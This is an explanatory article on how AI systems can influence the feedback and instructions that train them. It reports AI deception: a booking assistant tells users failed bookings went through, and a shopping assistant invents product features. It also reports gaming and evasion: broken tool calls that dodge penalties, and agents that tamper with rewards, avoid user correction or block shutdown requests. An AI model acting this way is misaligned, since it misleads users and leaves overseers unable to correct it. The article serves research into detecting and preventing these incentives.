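# Measuring an AI system's influence on the feedback that trains or instructs it

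## How a system can influence the feedback it receives

In machine learning, influence on feedback is an AI system's effect on the human responses from which it learns. A music service learns from clicks, a chat assistant from thumbs-up ratings, and a coding assistant from the edits that programmers keep. By the time people respond, they have heard, read or used the system's output, and it may have changed them. A system can also influence the instructions it receives. For example, someone who asks an assistant to plan a holiday may want a different holiday after ten minutes of conversation. This matters because a system can raise its score by changing the person, the person's judgement or the data without doing better work, and the score alone doesn't show whether the work improved.

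### The loop and its vocabulary

When a person reacts to what a system does, software records the reaction as a feedback signal, such as a click, a rating, a comparison or a correction. Training on many such records changes how the system acts later. If the system is an assistant that follows instructions, the person can also react with a new instruction, which can change what the assistant does within the same conversation, without training.

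*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training loop at the coding tool Cursor that takes about five hours. The company gave programmers a version of its coding model, Composer, turned their reactions into scores, adjusted the model, tested it for regressions and released the result. Other loops take months and involve no ratings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, notes that a loop can arise whenever a model's training data come from the same population that later relies on its predictions.

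Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions or outputs with a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the policy, the rule the system uses to choose them, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT. In the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the reward signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

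Having people score every output costs a lot, and their scores are inconsistent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) eases both problems. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains it, raters see two outputs and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. The policy then trains against the reward model. In the usual formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ for a prompt x is

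P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The formula includes the rater's choice but not the reason for it, so picking y₁ because it is correct has the same effect on r as picking it because it sounds correct. Developers can also repeat the procedure with new comparisons of the updated model's outputs, and some of those comparisons may come from people whom earlier versions have affected.

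Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, put this into a formal model. They use "feedback" for any information that guides learning, and they separate the true feedback D from the observed feedback D̃, which is all that the system receives:

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁).

S is the state of the world, K is what the system asked of the person, and c is a "corruption function". Standard reinforcement learning assumes that c leaves the feedback unchanged. But S includes the user's mood, beliefs and sources of information, and the system's actions change S. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any feedback mechanism is open to influence, though this does not establish how large the influence is.

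### Five routes

The first route is to change what the person wants. A news recommender that keeps showing a reader one side of a political question may shift the reader's opinion, after which the reader clicks on more of the same. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this an individual feedback loop, because the system's decision affects the person and not just what the system can observe about them. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. This route is hard to detect because the user's ratings are sincere.

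A person can also misjudge whether they got what they wanted, even when what they want hasn't changed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers who could not see the products' specifications. In one exchange, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. An assistant trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation claimed that two of them did. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while their true utility fell below zero. Buying nothing scores zero on this scale, so the average customer would have been better off not buying anything. A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the customers based that prediction on what the assistant told them.

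The customers in that training were language models, but ratings from real users show a similar gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found a higher share of thumbs-up ratings in exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions than in conversations generally. Where the distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. People may not mark down a falsehood they still believe. The comparison also can't rule out that people who come looking for agreement might simply give higher ratings.

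Average feedback can improve because dissatisfied users leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognisers that work worse for non-native speakers, who then give up on the product. The remaining recordings come from native speakers, so the next version may work even less well for the people who left, while the average rating goes up. Outputs can also go missing from the data. Composer's developers at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model could therefore avoid the penalty for failing a hard task by making a broken call, and it learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In RLHF, the model can influence feedback because it writes the outputs that raters compare, and *Alignment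 Tampering* (2026) shows that a bias in those outputs can pass into the preference data.

In the fourth route, the system alters the record of the feedback without influencing the person. For example, a household assistant with access to its owner's e-mail might fill in the manufacturer's satisfaction survey itself. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the system. Tampering breaks the link between the two. For example, the system might rewrite the program that computes the reward, feed that program false inputs, or interfere with the feedback that trains it. To illustrate this, Kumar and colleagues built a simulated room where the agent's task is to collect apples and its reward is stored as the distance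 between two blocks. The agent can change the reward by pushing the blocks, without collecting any apples. Pushing one block corrupts the reading temporarily, and pushing the other corrupts it permanently.

Finally, a system can change what the person asks for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a booking assistant on ratings from simulated users, who tended to rate it lower when it admitted that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to lie to users that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk them out of the trip, which would leave no failure to report, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

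*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as a judge to trace who introduced each goal and requirement in 638 real conversations with chat assistants. The assistants did 11–26% of the goal-shaping, and their share rose as the goals became more detailed. In data analysis, they introduced more requirements than the users did. Often the user thought of something to add after seeing the assistant's draft, which means the draft had a causal effect on the next instruction, and usually a welcome one.

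*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants. When the instruction was to cancel but the assistant wrote a suspension letter, 75% of users sent the letter. Eleven of those who sent it still said they wanted to cancel.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are a safeguard against these problems. They reason that people with real work to do are harder to satisfy than a benchmark, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But the reward may not capture what users want, because it can miss failures that users don't report. Engineers could find broken tool calls once they looked for them, but a traveller who wrongly believes that a flight is booked won't complain, and neither will one whom the system has persuaded to stay at home.

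### Influence, incentive and intent

Influence, an incentive to influence, and intent to influence are different things, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. Influence is a causal effect, the difference between the feedback people gave and the feedback they would have given had the system acted in some stated baseline way. A training setup creates an incentive to influence if changing the source of feedback would raise the system's score. Researchers often look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which map what affects what. Intent is a claim about the agent, roughly that it chose an action because of the effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats incentives and intent as separate axes. Any of the three can occur without the others.

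A system can influence people even if nobody planned the influence and no score depends on it. For example, a radio station with a fixed playlist can change its listeners' taste. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an untrained system that behaves manipulatively by chance, which is possible but extremely unlikely.

A system may have an incentive to influence its feedback and still not act on it. It may have too little power over people, too little training, or too short a horizon, meaning that too few future steps count towards its score. A recommender, for example, can't get a user addicted in one step. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that in one setting RLHF raised human approval of a model's answers to reading questions by 9.4% while correctness barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this evidence in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence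 in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut the stories off so early that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that it never showed the reward model the story. When they fixed both faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation of the reward model disappeared. They accept that the incentive to mislead is real, but the model didn't act on it in the corrected run. They reran only one setting, without the human raters, so this doesn't settle what RLHF does in general.

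*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for intent that doesn't require inspecting a system's internal states. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew this would happen but did not intend it, because he would have had no reason to spare the garage even if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

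The same question applies to a music service whose playlists shift its listeners towards dance music. Suppose the shift were certain to happen under a different playlist too. If that playlist would then score just as well, the shift was part of the reason for the original choice. If the original would still score better, the shift does not seem to have been part of the reason, as with Alice's car.

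A system can also intend to influence its feedback without succeeding and without being rewarded for it by the developer. The test for intent uses the system's own model of the world, which may be wrong, so a system may flatter users to raise its ratings even if they ignore the flattery. Carroll and colleagues point out that language models learn manipulative behaviour from internet text. A model could therefore plan to manipulate its ratings even in a product whose developer never trains on them.

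### Forty clicks become sixty

Suppose a music service's listeners used to click on 40 of every 100 recommendations and now click on 60. The service may have become better at recommending songs that suit their taste. For example, if listeners click on 80% of the songs that suit them and none of the others, an increase in suitable recommendations from 50 to 75 per 100 would raise clicks from 40 to 60.

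Alternatively, the songs may have stayed the same while the listeners changed. After months of hearing the same selection, three quarters of it suits them, up from half. The measured increase is the same as if the songs had changed to suit the listeners.

The average click rate can also rise without any individual changing. For example, if half the recommendations go to enthusiasts, who click 60 times per 100, and half go to casual listeners, who click 20 times per 100, the average is 40. If the casual listeners get bored and leave, the average rises to 60.

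A bigger sample of clicks would only measure the 60 more precisely. Telling the explanations apart takes different comparisons, such as following the listeners who stayed, or playing the old selection to today's audience:

| Explanation | All clicks per 100 | Clicks per 100 by listeners who stayed | Today's listeners, given the old selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better service | 40, then 60 | 40, then 60 | 40 |
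| Changed taste | 40, then 60 | 40, then 60 | 60 |
| Changed mix of users | 40, then 60 | 60, then 60 | 60 |

A service normally looks at the first column of numbers, which is useless for this purpose. Neither of the other two columns is enough by itself. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender with the same problem. One policy matches each user's taste and another shows only addictive material, but users watch what either one recommends every time. The policies' scores differ only for a hypothetical user who is immune to the addictive material, because the second policy then scores zero.

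Even the full table doesn't show that the service changed anyone's taste, because changing fashion might explain the extra clicks. Suppose similar listeners who had heard random songs during those months would now click on 50 of every 100 songs in the old selection. Then ten of the twenty extra clicks are due to fashion and ten to the service's influence on taste.

This leaves three tasks: estimating how far the feedback, and the people giving it, have moved from where they would have been under a stated baseline; attributing the difference, since better songs also produce extra clicks, which are desirable; and penalising the unwanted part so that training stops favouring it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) urge designers to do something close to this before they release a recommender. They object that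 standard engagement measures place no value on preference change in either direction, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged. However, the penalty works only as well as the attribution is accurate. If fifteen of the twenty extra clicks came from better songs and the penalty cancels all twenty, the service has no incentive to find better songs.

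## Finding an incentive to influence feedback in a causal diagram

A designer can look for an incentive to influence feedback before a system collects any feedback, by drawing a diagram of what affects what. Decision analysts have long used such diagrams, called influence diagrams, to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict which parts of the world a system would gain from changing, given what its training rewards.

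### Nodes and arrows

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn. In a causal influence diagram, a square represents his decision, and a diamond, called the utility node, represents his goal, green grass. Circles, called chance nodes, represent everything else that matters, such as the weather and the forecast.

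An arrow means that one thing can directly affect another, so arrows run from the weather and the watering to the grass. Arrows into a decision instead show what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The man reads the forecast first, so an arrow runs from the forecast to the watering. No arrow runs from the watering to the weather, because he can't change the weather.

The arrows in a causal diagram cannot form a cycle, so a feedback loop has to be spread out over time, with separate nodes for a reader's opinions before and after the recommendations.

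The arrows also leave out how strong each effect is. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates the graph from the model, which adds the values each node can take and the probabilities that link the nodes. The decision node's probabilities are not set in advance but come from the agent's policy. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

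### The recommender's diagram

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user to maximize clicks. Its diagram starts with a chance node for the user's original opinions. The system can't see these directly, so a second chance node represents its model of them, with an arrow from the opinions to the model. Another arrow goes from the model to the decision node, the choice of posts, because the model is the information the system has when it chooses.

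Reading the posts may change the user. The next node is therefore the user's influenced opinions, with arrows from the original opinions and from the posts. The utility node is clicks. Whether someone clicks depends on the post and on what that person thinks by then, so arrows run to clicks from the posts and from the influenced opinions. This leaves two routes from the decision to the score:

posts → clicks

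posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to use the direct route and pick posts that suit the user. The route through the user's opinions could reward polarising posts if they make the user click more predictably.

### What counts as an incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely using a hypothetical swap, in which the agent's decision stays the same but the variable takes the value that a different decision would have given it. The agent has the incentive if the swap would change its expected score.

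In symbols, let X be the variable, U the total utility and o the information the agent has when it chooses. X_d is the value X would have had under an alternative decision d, and U(X_d) is the utility if X takes that value and the actual decision stands. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In the lawn article, Everitt and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through X affects the score.

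Suppose a user starts out moderate, and seeing political posts turns them into a partisan. Partisans click on 60 of every 100 political posts, moderates click on 30, and both click on 40 of every 100 apolitical posts. The system gets the most clicks by showing political posts, which get 60 clicks per 100. If the user saw the same political posts but stayed moderate, as they would have with apolitical posts, they would click on only 30. The system therefore has an incentive to change the user's opinions.

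Now suppose that moderates also click on 60 of every 100 political posts. Political posts are still the best choice, and they still turn the user into a partisan. But swapping the opinions no longer changes the number of clicks, so there is no incentive to influence the user's opinion, and the change in it is a side effect.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

Designers rarely have such numbers, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone is enough to tell whether an incentive is possible. A graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

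The path is necessary because the swap makes no difference without it. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would have left X as it was, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X can't change the score.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows that whenever the path exists, at least one set of numbers produces the incentive. In its construction, the agent chooses 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. The agent does best by choosing 1, which scores 1. If the agent chooses 1 but X takes the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the score drops to 0.

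In the recommender, the influenced opinions lie on such a path. The system might well get more clicks if it could rewrite the original opinions too, but they came before the posts, so no arrow leads to them from the decision and they are not on such a path.

Carey (2024) proves in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the same graphical path criterion also applies to intent, as Ward and colleagues define it, but on a graph of the world as the agent believes it to be.

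### Cutting the path

Designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, as Carey and colleagues point out, but they can change the objective. In the redesigned recommender, the utility node is no longer actual clicks. It is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Arrows run to this node from the posts and from the model of the original opinions, and none runs from the influenced opinions. The path

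posts → influenced opinions → clicks

has lost its last arrow. The direct path from posts to predicted clicks is still there, so the system still has a reason to find posts that the user would like. With the first set of numbers above, the model expects a moderate to click on 30 political posts or 40 apolitical ones, and the system switches to apolitical posts.

The redesign works only if the prediction is about the original user. A model trained on long browsing histories learns from people whom earlier posts have already changed, so its predictions include the effect that the redesign was supposed to exclude. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest showing only one post to each user.

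Carey uses a slightly different objective, the number of clicks the user would give after seeing posts that change nobody's preferences. Nobody can observe this number for a user who has seen other posts, so estimating it requires assumptions about how opinions affect behaviour. Researchers call such redesigns path-specific objectives because the system's score excludes the effects of its decisions along a chosen causal path.

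A designer can also cut the path at the other end, between the decision and the variable. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that is rewarded for accurate predictions. If people trust it, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. The path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward.

One proposal, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whether or not it was right. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later earns 1 or −1 depending on the answer's accuracy. The reward therefore depends on the answer only when the answer can't affect the world. The drawback is that nobody can use the answers that train the system.

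### Rocks and diamonds

In the recommender, clicks are the score and only the user can change. The reward itself may also be something the agent can reach, especially if people keep correcting it. The analysis of reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues studies this case in a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and not rocks, to a goal area. At each step the agent receives

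R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, which flips the sign when the agent steps on it. Another tile represents the user, who sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1 whenever the agent visits. The reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the user corrects it.

The agent can tamper with the reward function directly by stepping on the θ tiles. It can also avoid the correction by walking around the user. This second behavior is feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with the feedback that trains or updates the reward function but does not change the function's code.

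The formal definition covers both. Designers assume that the reward function will come to match the intended one if certain conditions hold, in this case that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the θ tiles. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Visiting a θ tile therefore counts as tampering only because the designers' conditions exclude it, not because of anything in the grid itself. For a chat assistant, one such condition might be that it hasn't misled users about what it did when they rate its answer.

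An optimal agent of the standard kind sets both θs to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. One of each in the goal area now earns 2, where the intended reward would be 0. In the diagram, the designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state of the grid:

action → state → reward

The tampering runs along another path:

action → reward function → reward

### The fixes as missing arrows

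One proposed fix is for the agent to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. Later versions of the function then have no arrow to the rewards that the agent is currently trying to raise, and the tampering path is gone. But a longer one may remain:

action now → later reward function → later action → later state → reward

If the user changes the reward function, the agent will act differently afterwards, and its new behavior will score lower under the current reward function. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The fix removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function but leaves the incentive to avoid feedback.

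An agent can instead plan as if it would keep following its present reward function whatever the user does. This removes the arrow from the later reward function to the later action, which removes the incentive to prevent a correction. In the grid, such an agent doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds. However, it has no reason to seek correction either. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would presumably never go there and would keep collecting rocks.

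Another option is to make the reward depend on what the user intends, which the agent can't change, and to treat the user's corrections only as evidence of that intent. Corrections then affect the reward only through what the agent does after learning from them, so the agent's only remaining incentive to influence them is to make them more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this can still be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to supply a correct account of how corrections relate to intentions, because the agent never observes the intended reward.

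A related design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent can learn to predict that reward function from how users normally make corrections. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

All these results depend on other arrows being absent from the diagram, such as one from the reward function directly to the world. That assumption fails if others can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues say that such assumptions are easy to miss without a causal model, which may be the most practical argument for drawing one.

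The agent can also leave the reward function alone and corrupt its own observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The booking assistant did something similar when it told users their trips were booked, because the users then rated a false account of the result. The proposed remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, because an agent that adds fake diamonds to its view can still keep track of where the real ones are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

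### Where the method falls short

A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible but doesn't prove that one exists. The two sets of click numbers above share the same graph, yet only one creates an incentive. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to rule incentives out, which they can do when there is no path. *Agent Incentives* adds that the graph can't be used to compare the strength of incentives. Almost any recommender trained on clicks over time will have a path through its users' opinions, so finding one helps the designer decide where to measure but doesn't predict the result.

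An incentive also does not show what a trained system will do, since the definition concerns optimal policies. According to the reward-tampering analysis, its results matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them.

The conclusions also depend on having the right graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem than it sounds, because many arrows follow from the designer's own choices. The designer does choose which arrows go into the reward, but the arrows between posts, moods and opinions are claims about people that can only be settled with data.

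Carey and colleagues add that the lack of an incentive to influence a variable offers little reassurance if variables act as proxies for one another. Suppose a redesign removes the incentive to influence users' political opinions but leaves an incentive to influence their anger. If angry users also become more partisan, the system may shift opinions much as it did before.

Whether the diagram shows an incentive can depend on which part of the system is called the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the total future reward of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent, its action affects the reward through the future state, so an incentive on the future state is possible. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate and the future state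 is a side effect, so the diagram no longer shows that incentive even though the system behaves the same way.

The redesigned recommender also replaces a real outcome with a prediction. Predicting the original user's clicks removes the incentive to influence feedback, but predicting long-term engagement does not. A diagram that leaves out how each predictor was trained does not show this difference.

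A system can also shift a variable systematically with no incentive to do so. With the second set of click numbers, the redesigned recommender still shows political posts, because even moderates like them, and the user still becomes a partisan. Carey introduces the term "impact incentive" for such cases. An impact incentive exists when every optimal policy leaves the variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. On the graph, this is possible whenever the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects them, so the redesign doesn't rule it out.

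Designers could subtract a penalty for moving opinions away from the baseline. The penalty would be part of the utility, so it would create a new path from posts through opinions to the score. As Carey notes, the agent would then have an instrumental control incentive on opinions and would try to hold them near the baseline. Designers may want this if outside content creators are pushing users towards extremism, but it is less desirable if users are discovering new interests for themselves.

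Such a penalty also requires an estimate of what each user would have thought under the baseline policy. Carey suggests avoiding this estimate by comparing the whole distribution of opinions under the two policies, which an experiment can measure. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If half the users move left and half move right, so that the two halves swap positions, the distribution stays the same.

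### Recent uses

*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a training method that rewards an agent only for the current step and for an overseer's approval of that step. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can have a control incentive on every later state and reward. The paper proves that its method limits this incentive to the state and rewards of the current step. This rules out an incentive to act now to get better feedback many steps later. The agent can still have an incentive to influence the approval itself, because the path from the action through the resulting state to the overseer's approval remains.

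Researchers have also extended the diagrams to cover several decision-makers. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram includes only one agent's choices, while multi-agent diagrams also treat the other parties as acting strategically. Users can be strategic too. For example, a user might avoid clicking on a video so they won't be shown more like it. An ordinary diagram treats that user as a chance node whose habits stay fixed when the system changes.

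Everitt and colleagues warn in the lawn article that the single-agent criterion can miss incentives when other parts of a system adapt. In their example, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path runs from the actor's action through the state of the world to that score. But because the critic learns to predict the real reward, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. A chat assistant trained against a reward model has a similar structure if developers keep updating the reward model with new user ratings.

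*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses causal diagrams to formalise a related problem, that of getting an AI system to report what it knows. This would matter to anyone who has to rate work they can't check.

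## Steering the reward an agent learns or the instructions it gets

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a reward function that the user may correct. Other agents start without a settled goal and have to learn what to do, for example by asking someone. If an agent learns its goal while already pursuing reward, it can gain by learning a goal that yields high reward instead of the one people intend. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when an agent can do this and what it does as a result.

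### Learning a goal on the job

An agent's history is the full record of its actions and the observations that follow them. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward-learning process as a rule that turns each complete history into probabilities over reward functions. "Ask the user once and do what they say" fits this definition. An undesirable rule like "write a goal on the ground and follow it" also fits, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything.

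If P(R | h) is the probability that history h gives to reward function R, a policy π is worth

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h).

The policy affects this total by changing how well the history scores under each reward function, which is ordinary good work, and by changing which reward function the history makes likely.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer settles the question. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

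Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a version of this, in a small grid that contains both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the robot's score. They treated the mother's answer as correct. When the parents disagreed as above, the robot learned to walk to the mother, hear the answer it could already predict, and walk back to the money, for a score of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9, but the learning process only counts answers the robot has heard. The detour is strictly dominated, meaning it scores worse than the direct route under both reward functions.

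When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot took the money without asking them, and its true score was −0.1. Until it asked, the learning process gave each career a probability of one half, so taking the money was nominally worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would have committed the robot to the stethoscope, which was worth less than 1.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process is unriggable if no choice of policy changes the expected outcome of learning. More precisely, after any partial history hₘ, the average reward function

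Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy π. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction of its choosing. In a companion post, *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong compares this to a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. Looking at the coin takes an observer from 50% to certainty, with heads and tails equally likely. Turning the coin to heads also produces certainty, but always of the same kind.

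Some processes that sound sensible fail this test. Suppose an agent must find out which of two guards tells the truth and, once it is sure, adopt that guard's answer as its goal. If it expects an unwelcome answer, it can stop investigating just before it becomes sure.

A process is uninfluenceable if learning only uncovers facts about the environment. Some rule η links each possible environment μ to reward functions, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

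P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because nobody can expect to change their mind about an existing fact in a particular direction. If the child thinks there is a 60% chance that the parents have agreed on banking, the child must expect that figure to still be 60% on average after any investigation. If the child expected a different average, the child should have revised the figure already.

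The converse can fail. Suppose each parent independently says "banker" half the time. The child's choice of whom to ask then doesn't change the expected outcome, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no prior fact determines it. In the grid, the robot asked the father because he was closer. It expected to score 5.2 but scored 2.45 when judged by the mother's answers.

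Another of the paper's examples shows how much manipulation an unriggable process can allow. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. With either choice, the reward is equally likely to be for a win by white or by black, so the process is unriggable. The agent still switches, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

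Armstrong and colleagues prove that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. Any unriggable process then has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The extra environments may be ones that could never exist. In a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines a ghost with its own opinion about the child's career, which possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer exactly as often as before, but a single fact, the ghost's opinion, now determines both parents' answers.

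The two cases differ when the child gets extra information. A child who finds the mother's diary learns what she will say, and so has a reason to choose which parent to ask. Finding the ghost's diary gives the child no such reason, because both parents would give the ghost's answer.

### Two supervisors

The same analysis applies to instructions. Suppose an assistant may ask either of two supervisors what to do. Supervisor A assigns task 1 with probability 0.9, and supervisor B does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise they assign task 2. Completing task 1 pays 10 and completing task 2 pays 4, so the two choices are worth

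asking A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

asking B: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2.

The assistant gains 4.2 by choosing its instructor. It follows every instruction and does every task properly, so a review of its work would find nothing wrong.

Now suppose both supervisors read the same stock report, which calls for task 1 on 60% of days, and pass on what it says. Asking either supervisor is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so the gain from steering is zero.

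The assistant still has a reason to ask. If it is rewarded only for doing the task that the stock report calls for, the best it can do without asking is task 1 every day, which is worth 6. Asking adds 1.6. This gain comes from information, not steering, because the report calls for task 1 on 60% of days whatever the assistant does.

If the supervisors instead decide independently, each choosing task 1 with probability 0.6, asking either is again worth 7.6. But if the assistant can read A's notes first, it asks A when the notes show that A will choose task 1 and asks B otherwise, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7.6 = 9.04. With the shared stock report, reading the notes would gain it nothing.

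### Removing the reason to steer

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the counterfactual design described earlier. The agent then pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed policy. For the assistant, that goal could be the task it would have received from whichever supervisor was on duty. In the grid, the counterfactual robot adopted whatever the mother would have said, without needing to ask her, and scored 9.9 and 0.9 in the two cases above where the ordinary robot went wrong.

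This requires designers to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. That is a serious limitation, because the main reason to keep people involved is so that they can correct the goal.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) considers the case where people change an agent's goal midway. In its example, an agent heading to a target may receive a request to shut down. If the designer penalises refusal, the agent makes a detour to press a button that blocks requests. If the designer rewards acceptance, the agent goes out of its way to trigger requests. Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse without penalty, scores each action by its predicted value as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The score doesn't depend on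 whether a request arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one, and blocking one would only waste time. The method doesn't discourage blocking when it has no downside for the agent.

An agent can still gain by manipulating people even if its reward-learning process is uninfluenceable. A commenter on Armstrong's companion post describes an agent with a fixed reward for making its teacher smile. It has nothing to learn, so it passes both tests, yet it would gain by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. A recommender with a fixed reward for clicks passes for the same reason, although it may have an incentive to change its users' opinions. The two properties protect the choice of reward function from the agent's influence, but a designer still needs the causal diagram to check what the agent would do to people under that reward.

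Part of this problem is studied in research on assistance games, where a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on preferences only the person knows. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets those preferences change over time but fixes their sequence before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant can still have a reason to interfere with what the person sees, because the person's reaction may reveal what they want. That reason disappears if the person can communicate their preferences directly.

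### From definition to measurement

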